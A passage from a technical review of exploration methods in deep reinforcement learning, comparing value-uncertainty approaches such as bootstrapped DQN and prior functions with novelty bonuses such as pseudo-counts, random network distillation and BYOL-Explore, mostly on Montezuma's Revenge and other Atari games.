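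They present the result as learning curves, without a table of scores, and conclude that the prior network "can be absolutely critical to successful exploration". They varied the scale of the prior, so the test is good evidence that agreement among the heads was part of the problem. But three runs are few for a game in which a single run may or may not find the key. They also didn't test a novelty bonus on the same learner, and the game had no sticky actions, only a random number of idle steps at the start.

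Other evidence on prior functions is less favourable. Meng and colleagues cite a later study in which adding them to bootstrapped DQN brought no improvement. They argue that a fixed prior helps only in states on which the agent has rarely trained, since training eventually cancels it everywhere else. They therefore replaced it with fresh random noise, which they added to each head's training target at every update:

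target = r + γ·Q(s′, a′) + (1 + 0.05·max Q)·noise

The noise grows with the value estimates, so it still matters in games with large scores. Adding the noise left the best score the same or higher on 30 of the 49 games, and the score at the end of training the same or higher on 33. On Montezuma's Revenge the agent still scored 0, and on Venture its best score fell from 1,700 to 0.

Noise that keeps changing is poorly suited to games with rare rewards because, as on the chains, it mostly averages out before it passes back to the start. It may help an agent leave a mediocre policy, as Meng and colleagues intended, without helping it plan a long route to an unknown room.

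### Passing uncertainty back from later states

An agent can also keep a single value estimate and learn how uncertain it is separately. Ordinary value learning relies on the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is the next reward plus the value of whatever follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a similar equation for uncertainty:

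u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·π(a′ | s′)·u(s′, a′)

Here ν is the local uncertainty about the action itself, P is the expected probability of each next state s′, π is the probability that the policy then takes action a′, and the sum is over all next states and actions. They prove that u is at least the variance of the agent's beliefs about Q(s, a). The proof assumes that average rewards lie within known limits and that the agent cannot visit a state twice in one episode.

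The local uncertainty has two parts. One is the variance of the agent's beliefs about the average reward. The other is its uncertainty about where the action leads, multiplied by the square of the largest possible return. This treats any doubt about the next state as if the largest possible return might depend on it, so u can stay high after the best action is clear, and the agent may explore more than the task requires.

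To choose an action, the agent draws a random number ζ for each one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ζ·√u(s, a).

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared this rule with a count bonus on a problem with two actions. One action led to a single reward that averaged 1. The other led through ten states whose rewards added up to 0 on average. The total reward had a variance of 1 in both cases.

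After n tries of each action, the agent's uncertainty about each total is a variance of 1/n. The equation gets this right for the long path because it adds variances (10 × 1/(10n) = 1/n). A count bonus adds standard deviations, so it overstates the uncertainty of long paths, as on the chains, here by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The agent would have to take the long path ten times as often as the short one before the two bonuses were equal. In 500 simulated runs, the bonus agent took much longer to settle on the better action than the agent using the equation, even with the best bonus weight from a sweep. The two agents also chose actions by different rules, so the difference in how they add uncertainty may not explain the whole gap.

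O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced epsilon-greedy in DQN with their rule and improved the results on 51 of 57 Atari games. This again shows an advantage over dithering, but not how large that advantage is where reward is rare.

The rule draws new random numbers at every step, so it has the same weakness on long routes as the agent that changed heads at every step of a chain. Suppose each wrong choice on the way to an unknown reward leads to states that the agent has already learned are worth 0. If its estimate for the correct action is also 0, the agent picks that action only half the time, so it reaches the reward no more often than if it acted at random, however large u is. It does better only if its estimate for the correct action is above 0.

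One remedy is to let the same random numbers affect every state. *Successor Uncertainties*, a 2019 paper by Janz, Hron and colleagues that Diaz-Bone and colleagues place in the same line of work, does this by splitting value into two factors. The agent describes each state and action by a list of features. It learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects to meet after taking action a in state s. If reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights w, then

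Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a).

All the agent's uncertainty about reward is now in w. If Σ is the covariance matrix of its beliefs about w, the variance of Q is ψᵀΣψ. A single draw of w gives values for all states, so a draw that makes a distant room look valuable also makes each step towards it look valuable.

*Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2019 by Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, changes how the agent chooses an action. The agent takes the action with the lowest value of

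Δ² / log(1 + σ²/ρ²)

where Δ is an estimate of how far the action falls short of the best one, σ² is the agent's uncertainty about the action's value, and ρ² is how much its return varies by chance. The logarithm measures how much the agent would learn. If two actions have the same Δ and σ² = 1, but ρ² is 1 for one and 9 for the other, the logarithm is 0.69 for the first and 0.11 for the second. The agent prefers the first because one trial of it is more informative.

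This requires the agent to distinguish what it does not know from what is random. Many strong Atari agents learn the whole distribution of possible returns, but Osband and colleagues showed in 2018 that this distribution does not measure what the agent does not know. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance and another always gives 0.9. An agent that chooses by sampling from the distribution of returns will take the first action half the time and get 0.4 less on average each time it does. More data will not change this, because the reward stays just as random.

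### Possible causes of the low scores

The 2016 result on Montezuma's Revenge shows that finding the key was not the only difficulty. Bootstrapped DQN found it after about 5 million decisions, but it is unclear how often it returned. Random actions may have interfered, because the agent kept epsilon-greedy during training and acted randomly 1% of the time. Reaching the key takes roughly 70 decisions, so about half of the attempts to follow a correct plan would have included at least one random action (1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 51%), although not every such action is fatal.

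The learning procedure probably hurt performance more. The agent stored records of its last million decisions and, after every fourth decision, trained on 32 records drawn at random. It therefore trained on each record about eight times before discarding it, or about once every 125,000 decisions. The learning rule passes value back one decision at a time. If the network learned about each screen separately, passing the value of the key back over 70 decisions from a single success would take about 70 × 125,000 = 8.75 million decisions, but the agent kept each record for only a million.

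What the network learns about one screen partly carries over to similar ones, so the real process can be faster, but the agent probably still has to reach the key many times before it learns the route. In 2016, Osband and colleagues suggested prioritised replay as a remedy but did not test it. All the agents in the 2018 experiment used it, so the results do not show how much it contributed.

Poor propagation of uncertainty is another possible cause, and some methods certainly suffer from it. Suppose an agent describes its belief about the value of a state by a mean m and a variance v. It trains this belief towards the value of the next state, for which it has mean M and variance V. If it treats the two as independent and minimises their expected squared difference, it minimises

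(m − M)² + v + V.

The loss is smallest at m = M and v = 0, so the agent's estimate for the earlier state has no uncertainty even though it is based entirely on an uncertain state. Osband and colleagues point out that most methods of this type for estimating value uncertainty used this loss, including one that learns how much noise to add to the network's weights. Bootstrapped DQN avoids the problem because each head learns from its own estimate of the next state. The experiment with two paths shows that propagating uncertainty incorrectly can hurt performance, but no experiment here isolates its effect on Montezuma's Revenge.

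The shared layers may also have made the heads too similar. Osband and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that sharing reduces the heads' diversity, and the heads shared no layers in the long-chain experiments, where the method worked well. On Atari they also dropped the random masks and trained every head on all the data, so only the heads' starting weights and separate targets could make them differ. They reported that each head still learned a distinct policy in several games, and that the share of data each head saw made little difference on Breakout. But Breakout gives rewards often, so the heads had plenty to learn from. They could differ there and still not differ in a game where every reward so far is zero. Meng and colleagues also blame the shared layers, but they tested only the added noise. A direct test would compare shared and separate networks on Montezuma's Revenge.

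Reward clipping is a weaker explanation. To keep training stable, the agent treated every reward above 1 as 1, so the key was worth 1 instead of 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 70 decisions away is worth about 0.5 at the start, which is easily enough to prefer over 0. Clipping therefore does not explain a failure to learn the way to the first key, though it could mislead the agent later, when it has to choose between a small reward and a large one.

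Of these causes, only agreement among the heads has been tested in a controlled experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, by varying the scale of the prior functions. The 2016 comparison with double DQN shows that following one head for an episode finds reward that dithering misses. The evidence that the agent fails to learn from rare success comes from its behaviour after it reached the key, and no experiment corrected that failure. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent needs to seek novelty for its own sake.

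### From Atari to mazes and robots

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues published DEVOTE, an attempt to repair this kind of agent by estimating task value and unfamiliarity separately. It has not been tested on Montezuma's Revenge or any other Atari game. All five of its test environments give the agent a direct description of the state, and the paper leaves learning from images to future work.

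DEVOTE trains one policy to maximize task reward alone and uses it to estimate the task's value. It trains a second policy to maximize task value plus the exploration term, and this policy collects all the experience. Keeping the two separate prevents exploration from lowering the estimate of how much reward the agent could get if it stopped exploring.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also changed the random functions that serve as priors. In a simple test, standard random networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data. An agent that had cancelled such a function at two points had nearly cancelled it everywhere in between, so it became confident about places it had never seen. They instead used sums of random waves, with a length scale that sets how quickly the function varies. They chose this scale separately for each environment after a preliminary search, which makes the results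 somewhat optimistic.

On eight standard prediction datasets, the new priors gave an unfamiliar and badly predicted point a higher uncertainty than a familiar one 84% of the time on average, compared with 75% for standard random networks and 73% for a bootstrapped ensemble. But the ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of the actual errors more closely, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the new priors.

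The last change addresses a network's declining ability to learn. As the agent explores, the places worth visiting change, so the network has to keep adjusting. In a U-shaped maze without reward, a growing fraction of the exploration network's units became nearly inactive, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. DEVOTE prevents this by moving the weights of its exploration networks halfway towards new random values every 250,000 steps, while leaving the estimate of task value alone. The same problem could also have affected the older Atari agents, but the 2016 and 2018 experiments did not test for it.

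Only the two robot tasks include task reward. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. It receives 2,500 for coming within a metre of the goal. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm starts with a cube in its grip and earns reward for lifting it up to a height of 15 centimetres. It receives 1,250 for bringing the cube to a target, but the lifting reward gives no information about the target's direction. In both tasks, the large reward is sparse, but the agent first learns to walk or lift from the smaller one. Montezuma's Revenge has no such smaller reward before the first key.

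DEVOTE outscored random network distillation, the ensemble with prior functions, soft actor-critic alone, and an agent with a bonus for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. It also reached the goals sooner than all four. Each method had five runs of 40 million steps.

One detail of DEVOTE's design conflicts with the argument of O'Donoghue and colleagues. DEVOTE first passed back the uncancelled random output with its sign, so positive and negative values along a path could offset each other. Passing back absolute values, which only add up, improved exploration in the spiral maze and on a simulated running robot. The same kind of accumulation made the count bonus too large in the problem with two paths. However, the maze and robot tests had no task reward, so overvaluing long unfamiliar paths did no harm there.

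## Novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge

In 2016, a DQN agent with a novelty bonus averaged 3,439 points on Montezuma's Revenge after half the usual experience, while bootstrapped DQN's best average was 100. Agents with later bonuses beat the human reference score of 4,753, and one agent did so without ever receiving the task reward. The game's layout explains much of this success, because a player has to do things that score points to see new rooms.

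### Counting screens that rarely repeat

Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so Bellemare and colleagues replaced the true visit count in their bonus with a pseudo-count. They derived it from a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is given the screens the agent has seen so far.

Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same screen after training on it once more. If the model worked by counting, ρ would be the number of earlier visits, N̂, divided by some total, n̂. One more visit would add 1 to both:

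ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.01. If seeing the screen once more raises this to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98, as if the agent had seen the screen about once before. If it raises the probability only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. A smaller increase gives a higher pseudo-count because the model has less left to learn about a familiar screen.

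The density model shrinks each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from neighbouring ones. A new screen that resembles earlier ones can therefore have a positive pseudo-count. Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, but stayed well below that number.

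The bonus for reaching a screen was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. It was 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

After 50 million frames, the agent with this bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 by 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

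Both agents also had a better way to learn from rare success than bootstrapped DQN did, because their training targets included the Monte Carlo return, the reward that actually followed an action. This carries the value of a key back to the start of the route at once, instead of one decision at a time. Without it, the bonus agent still explored much more than the agent with no bonus, but its value estimates soon became inaccurate and its performance fell. This supports the suspicion that slow learning held bootstrapped DQN back, but slow learning can't be the whole explanation, since the agent with Monte Carlo returns but no bonus found only two rooms. It is still unknown how far a task-value explorer would have got with the same returns.

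The size of the gain depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With A3C, the bonus raised the average score after 200 million frames from 0.06 to only 142.5. The average reached 1,127 when losing a life no longer ended the episode.

### Random network distillation

Density models are difficult to run on many copies of a game at once. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a bonus that needs only two ordinary neural networks:

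1. A fixed random network, the target, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns to output the same numbers.
2. The bonus for a screen is the squared difference between the two outputs.
3. The agent divides the bonus by a running measure of its spread, because the size of the raw error varies between games and over training.
4. The agent keeps two value estimates, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses, and adds them together.
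5. The learning algorithm, PPO, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the combined estimate.

The target's outputs are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to learn. The predictor's error can then show how much it has trained on similar screens. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

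With two value estimates, the agent can treat the end of a game differently for each kind of reward. The estimate of future task reward stops at "game over", but the estimate of future bonuses continues into the next game. Suppose a difficult jump might lead to a secret room. If dying ended all future bonuses, the agent would be too cautious to try the jump, even though dying only means playing through familiar rooms again. The estimate of task reward has to stop at the end of the game because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

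With sticky actions, the agent with a novelty bonus averaged 8,152 points at the end of training, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. It often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally completed the level. Each run used 1.97 billion frames, which is nearly ten times the usual number and just over a year of continuous play.

PPO's score of 2,497 without the bonus is a fairer baseline than DQN's score of 0, which would exaggerate what the bonus adds. Burda and colleagues note that even a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. It would therefore find the key around a hundred times in the customary 50 million decisions, and a strong learner can build on those successes without any special exploration method. However, the comparison with PPO covers only one learner and a very large amount of experience. Ali Taïga and colleagues later tested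 the same bonus under more usual conditions.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Burda and colleagues changed one part of the agent at a time. Letting the bonus stream continue after the end of a game helped the agent find more rooms but made little difference to its average score. Estimating the value of the bonus and the game reward separately did not help by itself, and a single estimate did slightly better when both streams ended with the game.

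Raising the discount factor for task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Rewards in this game can be hundreds of decisions apart, and a reward 500 decisions away keeps less than 1% of its value at 0.99 but about 61% at 0.999. Making the same change for the novelty bonus lowered the score.

Running more copies of the game in parallel also raised the average score, which reached 10,070 with 1,024 copies and 16 billion frames. The experimenters limited the predictor's training data so that the bonus would fade at the same rate however many copies the agent used. More copies therefore gave the policy more experience for learning a route to a new place before the bonus there disappeared.

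These comparisons are less certain than they look from the averages. When Burda and colleagues repeated one setting with ten runs instead of five, the results differed greatly, which they thought might be partly due to changes in their code. They also note that a few choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, can largely determine a run's result.

### Playing without task reward

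In the same study, agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700, although nothing in their training rewarded points.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents with only a novelty bonus, and no reward from the task, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The bonus was the agent's error in predicting the next screen from the current screen and its action. The agents made this prediction using a compressed description of the screen, because predicting raw pixels worked badly. They received no signal that a game had ended, since that signal can reveal a lot about the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

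The agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. Beating random play is a low standard, but some of the behaviour was impressive. In Breakout, each brick the agent hits creates a less familiar pattern, and losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to keep the ball in play. Another agent passed through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random play.

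In that study, Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange rewards to lead players through new situations, so novelty and score often coincide. The link is unusually strict in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player earns points for taking a key and for opening a door, and must do both to enter many of the rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching new screens must therefore learn actions that score points. But the bonus gives it no incentive to repeat those actions once they are familiar, so the scores of agents trained only on the bonus were not consistently high.

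A later agent, BYOL-Explore, allows a more direct comparison. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, trained it with task reward alone, with the bonus alone and with both. Like the curiosity agents, it earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see, but it learns its description of the screen as part of the same prediction problem:

- One network compresses each screen into 512 numbers, and another summarises the history of the game.
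- From this summary and the agent's next actions, the model predicts the compressed screens up to eight steps ahead.
- A slowly updated copy of the compressing network supplies the correct answers.
- The bonus for a screen is the total error of the earlier predictions about it. Errors below a running average earn nothing, so the agent concentrates on the largest surprises.

The table gives the highest average score during training on six of the ten games they tested.

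| Game | Human | Task reward only | Bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 160 | 5,147 | 13,518 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 1,499 | 25,176 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 91,921 | 200,081 | 358,270 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,705 | 5,496 | 33,131 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 13,541 | 796 | 17,015 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 671 | 101 | 1,980 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with only the novelty bonus scored 32 times as much as the agent with only the task reward. On Gravitar, the agent with only the task reward scored 17 times as much as the agent with only the bonus. The bonus alone beat the task reward alone on three of the ten games, all of which are in the table. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore a favourable test for novelty seeking, and success on it is weak evidence of how closely novelty follows reward in other tasks. Even there, adding the task reward to the bonus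 more than doubled the score.

BYOL-Explore's score of 13,518 is an average over only three runs, without sticky actions, so the agent may have benefited from the game's predictability. A version that kept the small prediction errors scored 5,093, and one that predicted only a single step ahead scored 6,702. Random network distillation scored 4,554 with the same learner, but in this test its bonus stream ended with the episode, which is known to reduce the number of rooms it finds.

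### Where novelty and score part

The link between novelty and score weakens towards the end of the first level. The player has to save two keys for the last two doors, although using them on easier doors would earn points immediately. In work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save its keys, and that it completed the level only when it happened to save them.

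Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that such situations remain unfamiliar because they are hard to get into. An agent exploring for task value would do this only while it estimated that the objects might lead to more reward, whereas the novelty bonus rewards the behavior until the predictor has learned those screens.

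### The noisy-television problem

Prediction error can stay high even in familiar situations, because some outcomes are random and remain unpredictable however much experience the agent has. Suppose an agent presses a button that turns a television black (0) or white (1) with equal chance. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every press. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect this bonus forever without learning anything, while its bonus for exploring a real room fades. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

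Burda and colleagues' curiosity study put such a television in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms, where the agent started as far as possible from a goal worth 1 point. Before the television was added, an agent without a bonus never found the goal, while an agent with a bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. When the maze had a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, learning was drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough.

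On Montezuma's Revenge, the same problem arose without a television. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues changed only the predictor's task, from matching the random network's output for the current screen to predicting its output for the next one. The average score fell from 8,152 to 400, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the agent's next step would take it through the doorway or leave it where it was, and the two outcomes look completely different.

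The score of 400 was also below the 2,497 that PPO reached with no bonus, so a badly chosen novelty bonus can be worse than using no bonus.

Random network distillation partly avoids this trap because it doesn't predict the future. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can in principle learn every output. But if a television shows a vast range of images, the predictor may never learn the outputs for all of them, and the agent may still get stuck. A count-based bonus has a similar weakness, since each new image can count as a new state.

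An agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty about value no longer has a reason to watch the television once it has learned that watching does not affect the task reward, even if it cannot predict the next image. Learning this requires value estimates that separate randomness from lack of data.

### Separating surprise from chance

BYOL-Explore does not solve the problem. Its learned description can omit some irrelevant detail, but any randomness that remains keeps producing prediction error. Guo and colleagues limited their main claim to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics" and left highly random games such as NetHack for later work.

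BYOL-Hindsight changes the model's task from predicting an outcome to explaining it afterwards. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, illustrate the idea with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on six and loses. The player could not have predicted this, but someone who knows the rules can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five, which explains the loss. A player who doesn't know the rules would still be puzzled, and could learn something by betting again.

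The agent applies this reasoning to every step. A network called the generator looks at the state x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a summary z of whatever chance contributed. A second network, f, then tries to reconstruct the outcome from x, a and z. The error is

‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖²

In the television example, z can record whether the screen turned black or white. The second network can then reconstruct the image with zero error.

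The generator could copy the whole outcome into z. The error would then be zero everywhere, including in rooms the agent had never seen, and the agent would have no reason to explore. Training therefore also penalises any z that depends on the state or action, so z should contain only the unpredictable part of the outcome. The bonus combines the reconstruction error with this penalty, and both should shrink to zero as the agent learns how the environment works.

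Jarrett and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge with no task reward, in three runs per agent. With sticky actions, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. This is good evidence that randomness caused the failure, because BYOL-Hindsight is the same method with the hindsight summary added. BYOL-Explore's score of 13,518 points is therefore a poor guide to how it would score with sticky actions.

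BYOL-Hindsight handles chance correctly, but its exploration is not tied to the task. If a room follows learnable rules that have nothing to do with reward, the agent still gets a bonus for learning them.

### Novel places within reach

All these methods add a changing bonus to the reward. By the time the policy has learned to reach a new place, the place may no longer be new. A bonus can also attract an agent to somewhere it has no way of getting to. Work published in September 2026 tackles both difficulties by having the agent choose a destination and then go there. The method, SUN, comes from Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, and it scores each possible destination g from the current state s by

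SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n(g)

Here n(g) is an estimate of how often the agent has visited g, and V(s, g) measures how easily the agent can reach g from s. If reaching g takes exactly τ steps, V is γ^τ, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent cannot reach g, V is 0.

Suppose γ is 0.99. A place 10 steps away with 100 visits scores 0.904/100, or about 0.009. A place 100 steps away with 5 visits scores 0.366/5, or about 0.073, so the agent prefers it. A place with a single visit scores 0 if the agent can no longer get back to it.

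The reward for learning to travel is always the same, 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, so it does not shift as places become familiar. The agent gives up on a destination if V falls below its value at the time of choosing, which suggests that it has taken a wrong turn or that its first estimate was too high. The visit count is also simpler than the density model of 2016. Whenever the agent stores a new state, it counts the stored states within a fixed distance and adds one to the count of each. (Never Give Up, a forerunner of Agent57, also estimates novelty from nearby states, but only within the current episode.)

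Yang and colleagues compared SUN with AdaGoal and DISCOVER, which measure a destination's novelty by how much several estimates of its value differ. They tested the methods on small grids, standard control problems and simulated robots, with 20 runs per environment. In a typical run, SUN's coverage of the available space, averaged over training, was 86%, compared with 79% for AdaGoal, 74% for DISCOVER and 40% for random actions. In two grids with places the agent could not always reach, scoring destinations on reachability as well as novelty made the agent choose impossible ones about an eighth as often as scoring on novelty alone.

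None of these tests included task reward, so they measure how well SUN covers an environment, not how quickly it learns a task. Yang and colleagues did not test it on Montezuma's Revenge. They argue that no kind of count works for images, because almost every image is unique and all the counts end up nearly the same. The 2016 result is a counterexample, since pseudo-counts from small grey images took an agent from 2 rooms to 15. Atari screens are simple, though, and the objection may well hold for more complex images.

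SUN can choose only among places the agent has already visited, and its score doesn't account for what the agent might see on the way. Yang and colleagues suggest combining SUN's measure of reachability with learned curiosity signals for tasks where the agent's observations are images. On Montezuma's Revenge, this combination would still have to give the agent a reason to save two keys for a room it has never seen.

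## Bonuses tested under equal conditions

In 2019, Ali Taïga and colleagues tested novelty bonuses on agents that all had the same learner and the same amount of experience. The bonuses still helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but on most other games they did no better than occasional random actions, and on some they did worse.

### One learner, several ways to explore

All the agents were versions of Rainbow, which learns from several steps at a time, uses prioritised replay and estimates the whole distribution of returns. Each trained for the usual 200 million frames, with sticky actions and five runs per game. The experimenters tried four bonuses: pseudo-counts from the simple density model of 2016, pseudo-counts from a neural density model, random network distillation, and a curiosity bonus given when the agent fails to predict the next screen.

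They also ran Rainbow with plain epsilon-greedy and with NoisyNets, which replaces each weight w in some layers with w + σ·ε, where the agent learns w and σ, and ε is drawn at random. NoisyNets uses no bonus, and it is the only method in the test that explores by adding noise that changes the value estimates.

The experimenters tuned each bonus for its final score on Montezuma's Revenge but left NoisyNets at its published setting, so the comparison on that game favours the bonuses. The simple pseudo-count, for which they tried eight values of β, scored about 5,000 points there, matching the newer bonuses. On five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy.

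Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, extended the benchmark to 60 games. The table gives average scores on four hard games and four easier ones after 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual training.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | NoisyNets | Simple pseudo-count | Curiosity | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
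| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,493 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 904 | 636 | 951 | 991 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 96 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,220 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,435 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 4,433 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 13,982 | 4,959 | 5,932 | 6,489 |
| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 17,515 | 0 | 58,349 | 66,996 |
| Robotank | 62 | 64 | 5 | 61 | 62 |

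At this stage, NoisyNets scored close to the best bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. It fell behind later, when random network distillation and both kinds of pseudo-count reached scores of about 5,000.

Researchers had classed Venture as hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy scored poorly on it. Rainbow with epsilon-greedy passed the human score of 1,188 within 50 million frames, so a better learning algorithm was enough. Scores on Gravitar and Private Eye remained far below human level, and the bonuses mostly failed to raise them. The one large exception was the curiosity bonus on Private Eye, but one or two runs that find a large reward can raise a five-run average this much.

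### Harm on ordinary games

A bonus changes what the agent maximises, so it can lead the agent away from points it has already learned to earn. After 50 million frames, the simple pseudo-count was behind epsilon-greedy on 41 of the 60 games, and it scored zero on Elevator Action. Random network distillation was much safer. It was ahead of epsilon-greedy on 33 games and behind on 26, but most of the differences were small.

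NoisyNets was ahead on only 31 games, but it more than doubled the epsilon-greedy score on Asterix, Demon Attack and Up 'n Down. Taïga and colleagues compared the methods by area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final score. By this measure, NoisyNets was the only method that clearly improved on epsilon-greedy across the whole collection.

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge could have made the bonuses too large for easier games. To check this, the experimenters retuned two of them on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. The best β for the simple pseudo-count fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and its gain over epsilon-greedy on Seaquest rose from 120% to 140%. The best β for random network distillation did not change. Neither bonus did better on easy games outside the tuning set, so the choice of tuning game doesn't explain the poor results.

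When training was extended to a billion frames, scores on the easier games kept rising under every method, but scores on most hard games levelled off or fell. On Montezuma's Revenge, only random network distillation gained from the longer training. However, the experimenters had chosen the settings for 200 million frames, and they expect tuning for a billion would improve the results.

They suggest that prioritised replay may make a bonus partly redundant. If the agent reaches a reward once, Rainbow can train on that record many times, so the agent has less need of a bonus that draws it back there. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the result for bootstrapped DQN, which had no prioritised replay and failed to learn from finding the first key.

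### The missing comparison between the two families

The benchmark is a fair test of bonuses against dithering, but a poor test of exploring for novelty against exploring for task value, because it did not include bootstrapped DQN or ensembles with prior functions. NoisyNets is a weak substitute for them, since training can shrink its noise even where the agent has little data. NoisyNets' lower final score on Montezuma's Revenge is therefore weak evidence of how a good task-value explorer would have done with the same learner.

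Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested a weakened form of random network distillation. They used only its bonus, without the original agent's supporting techniques, such as separate value estimates for bonus and task reward. They acknowledge that these techniques were critical to the agent's published score, and think they might help the other bonuses as well.

Other experiments have included methods from both families, but none of them fills the gap:

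- *Incentivizing Exploration* dates from the years of plain DQN. In full, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared novelty bonuses with epsilon-greedy and with Thompson sampling, another name for posterior sampling, on 14 Atari games. The bonus agents learned much faster than epsilon-greedy, but the learner was far weaker than Rainbow.
- Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, added noisy networks to PPO, the learning algorithm used in the original work on random network distillation. The noise did not consistently improve PPO. They suspect a technical mismatch, because PPO has to learn from actions chosen by its current policy and the noisy network is in effect a different policy.
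- The 2026 experiments with DEVOTE are a matched test of random network distillation and an ensemble with prior functions, but they include no Atari games.

In July 2026, Park and Lee's *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* tested five novelty bonuses with soft actor-critic on simulated robots with sparse or delayed reward. Their own bonus rewards the agent for being at the edge of the region it has explored. On a walking robot, the agent with this bonus averaged a return of 706, while the agents with the other four failed to learn. But the sparse tasks give reward only for reaching positions far from the start, so an agent that pushes outwards is well placed to find it, much as on Montezuma's Revenge. Park and Lee did not test any method based on uncertainty about value.

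A decisive experiment would give a full random network distillation agent and an ensemble with prior functions the same strong learner on the hard Atari games. It would also need to test them on procedurally generated games, whose layout changes from episode to episode. None of these comparisons meets either requirement.

### Constraining the bonus

If a bonus does harm by competing with task reward, one remedy is to let it decide only between policies that earn the same task reward. Chen and colleagues call their version Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). Let J_task(π) be the task reward that policy π can expect, and J_both(π) the sum of task reward and bonus. The agent should solve

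max_π J_both(π)  subject to  J_task(π) = max_π′ J_task(π′).

Suppose three policies earn 10, 10 and 9 in task reward, and 1, 3 and 8 in bonuses. An ordinary bonus agent picks the third policy, whose total is 17, and gives up a point of task reward. The constraint rules out that policy, so a constrained agent picks the second, whose total is 13.

In practice, the agent replaces the constraint with a weight α that it adjusts as it learns. It trains on the reward

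(1 + α)·e + i

where e is the task reward and i the bonus. In the example, any α above 4 makes the second policy better than the third.

Setting α requires knowing the best possible task reward, which the agent does not know. It therefore trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses that as the standard. The rule for α is

α ← α − η·[J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy)]

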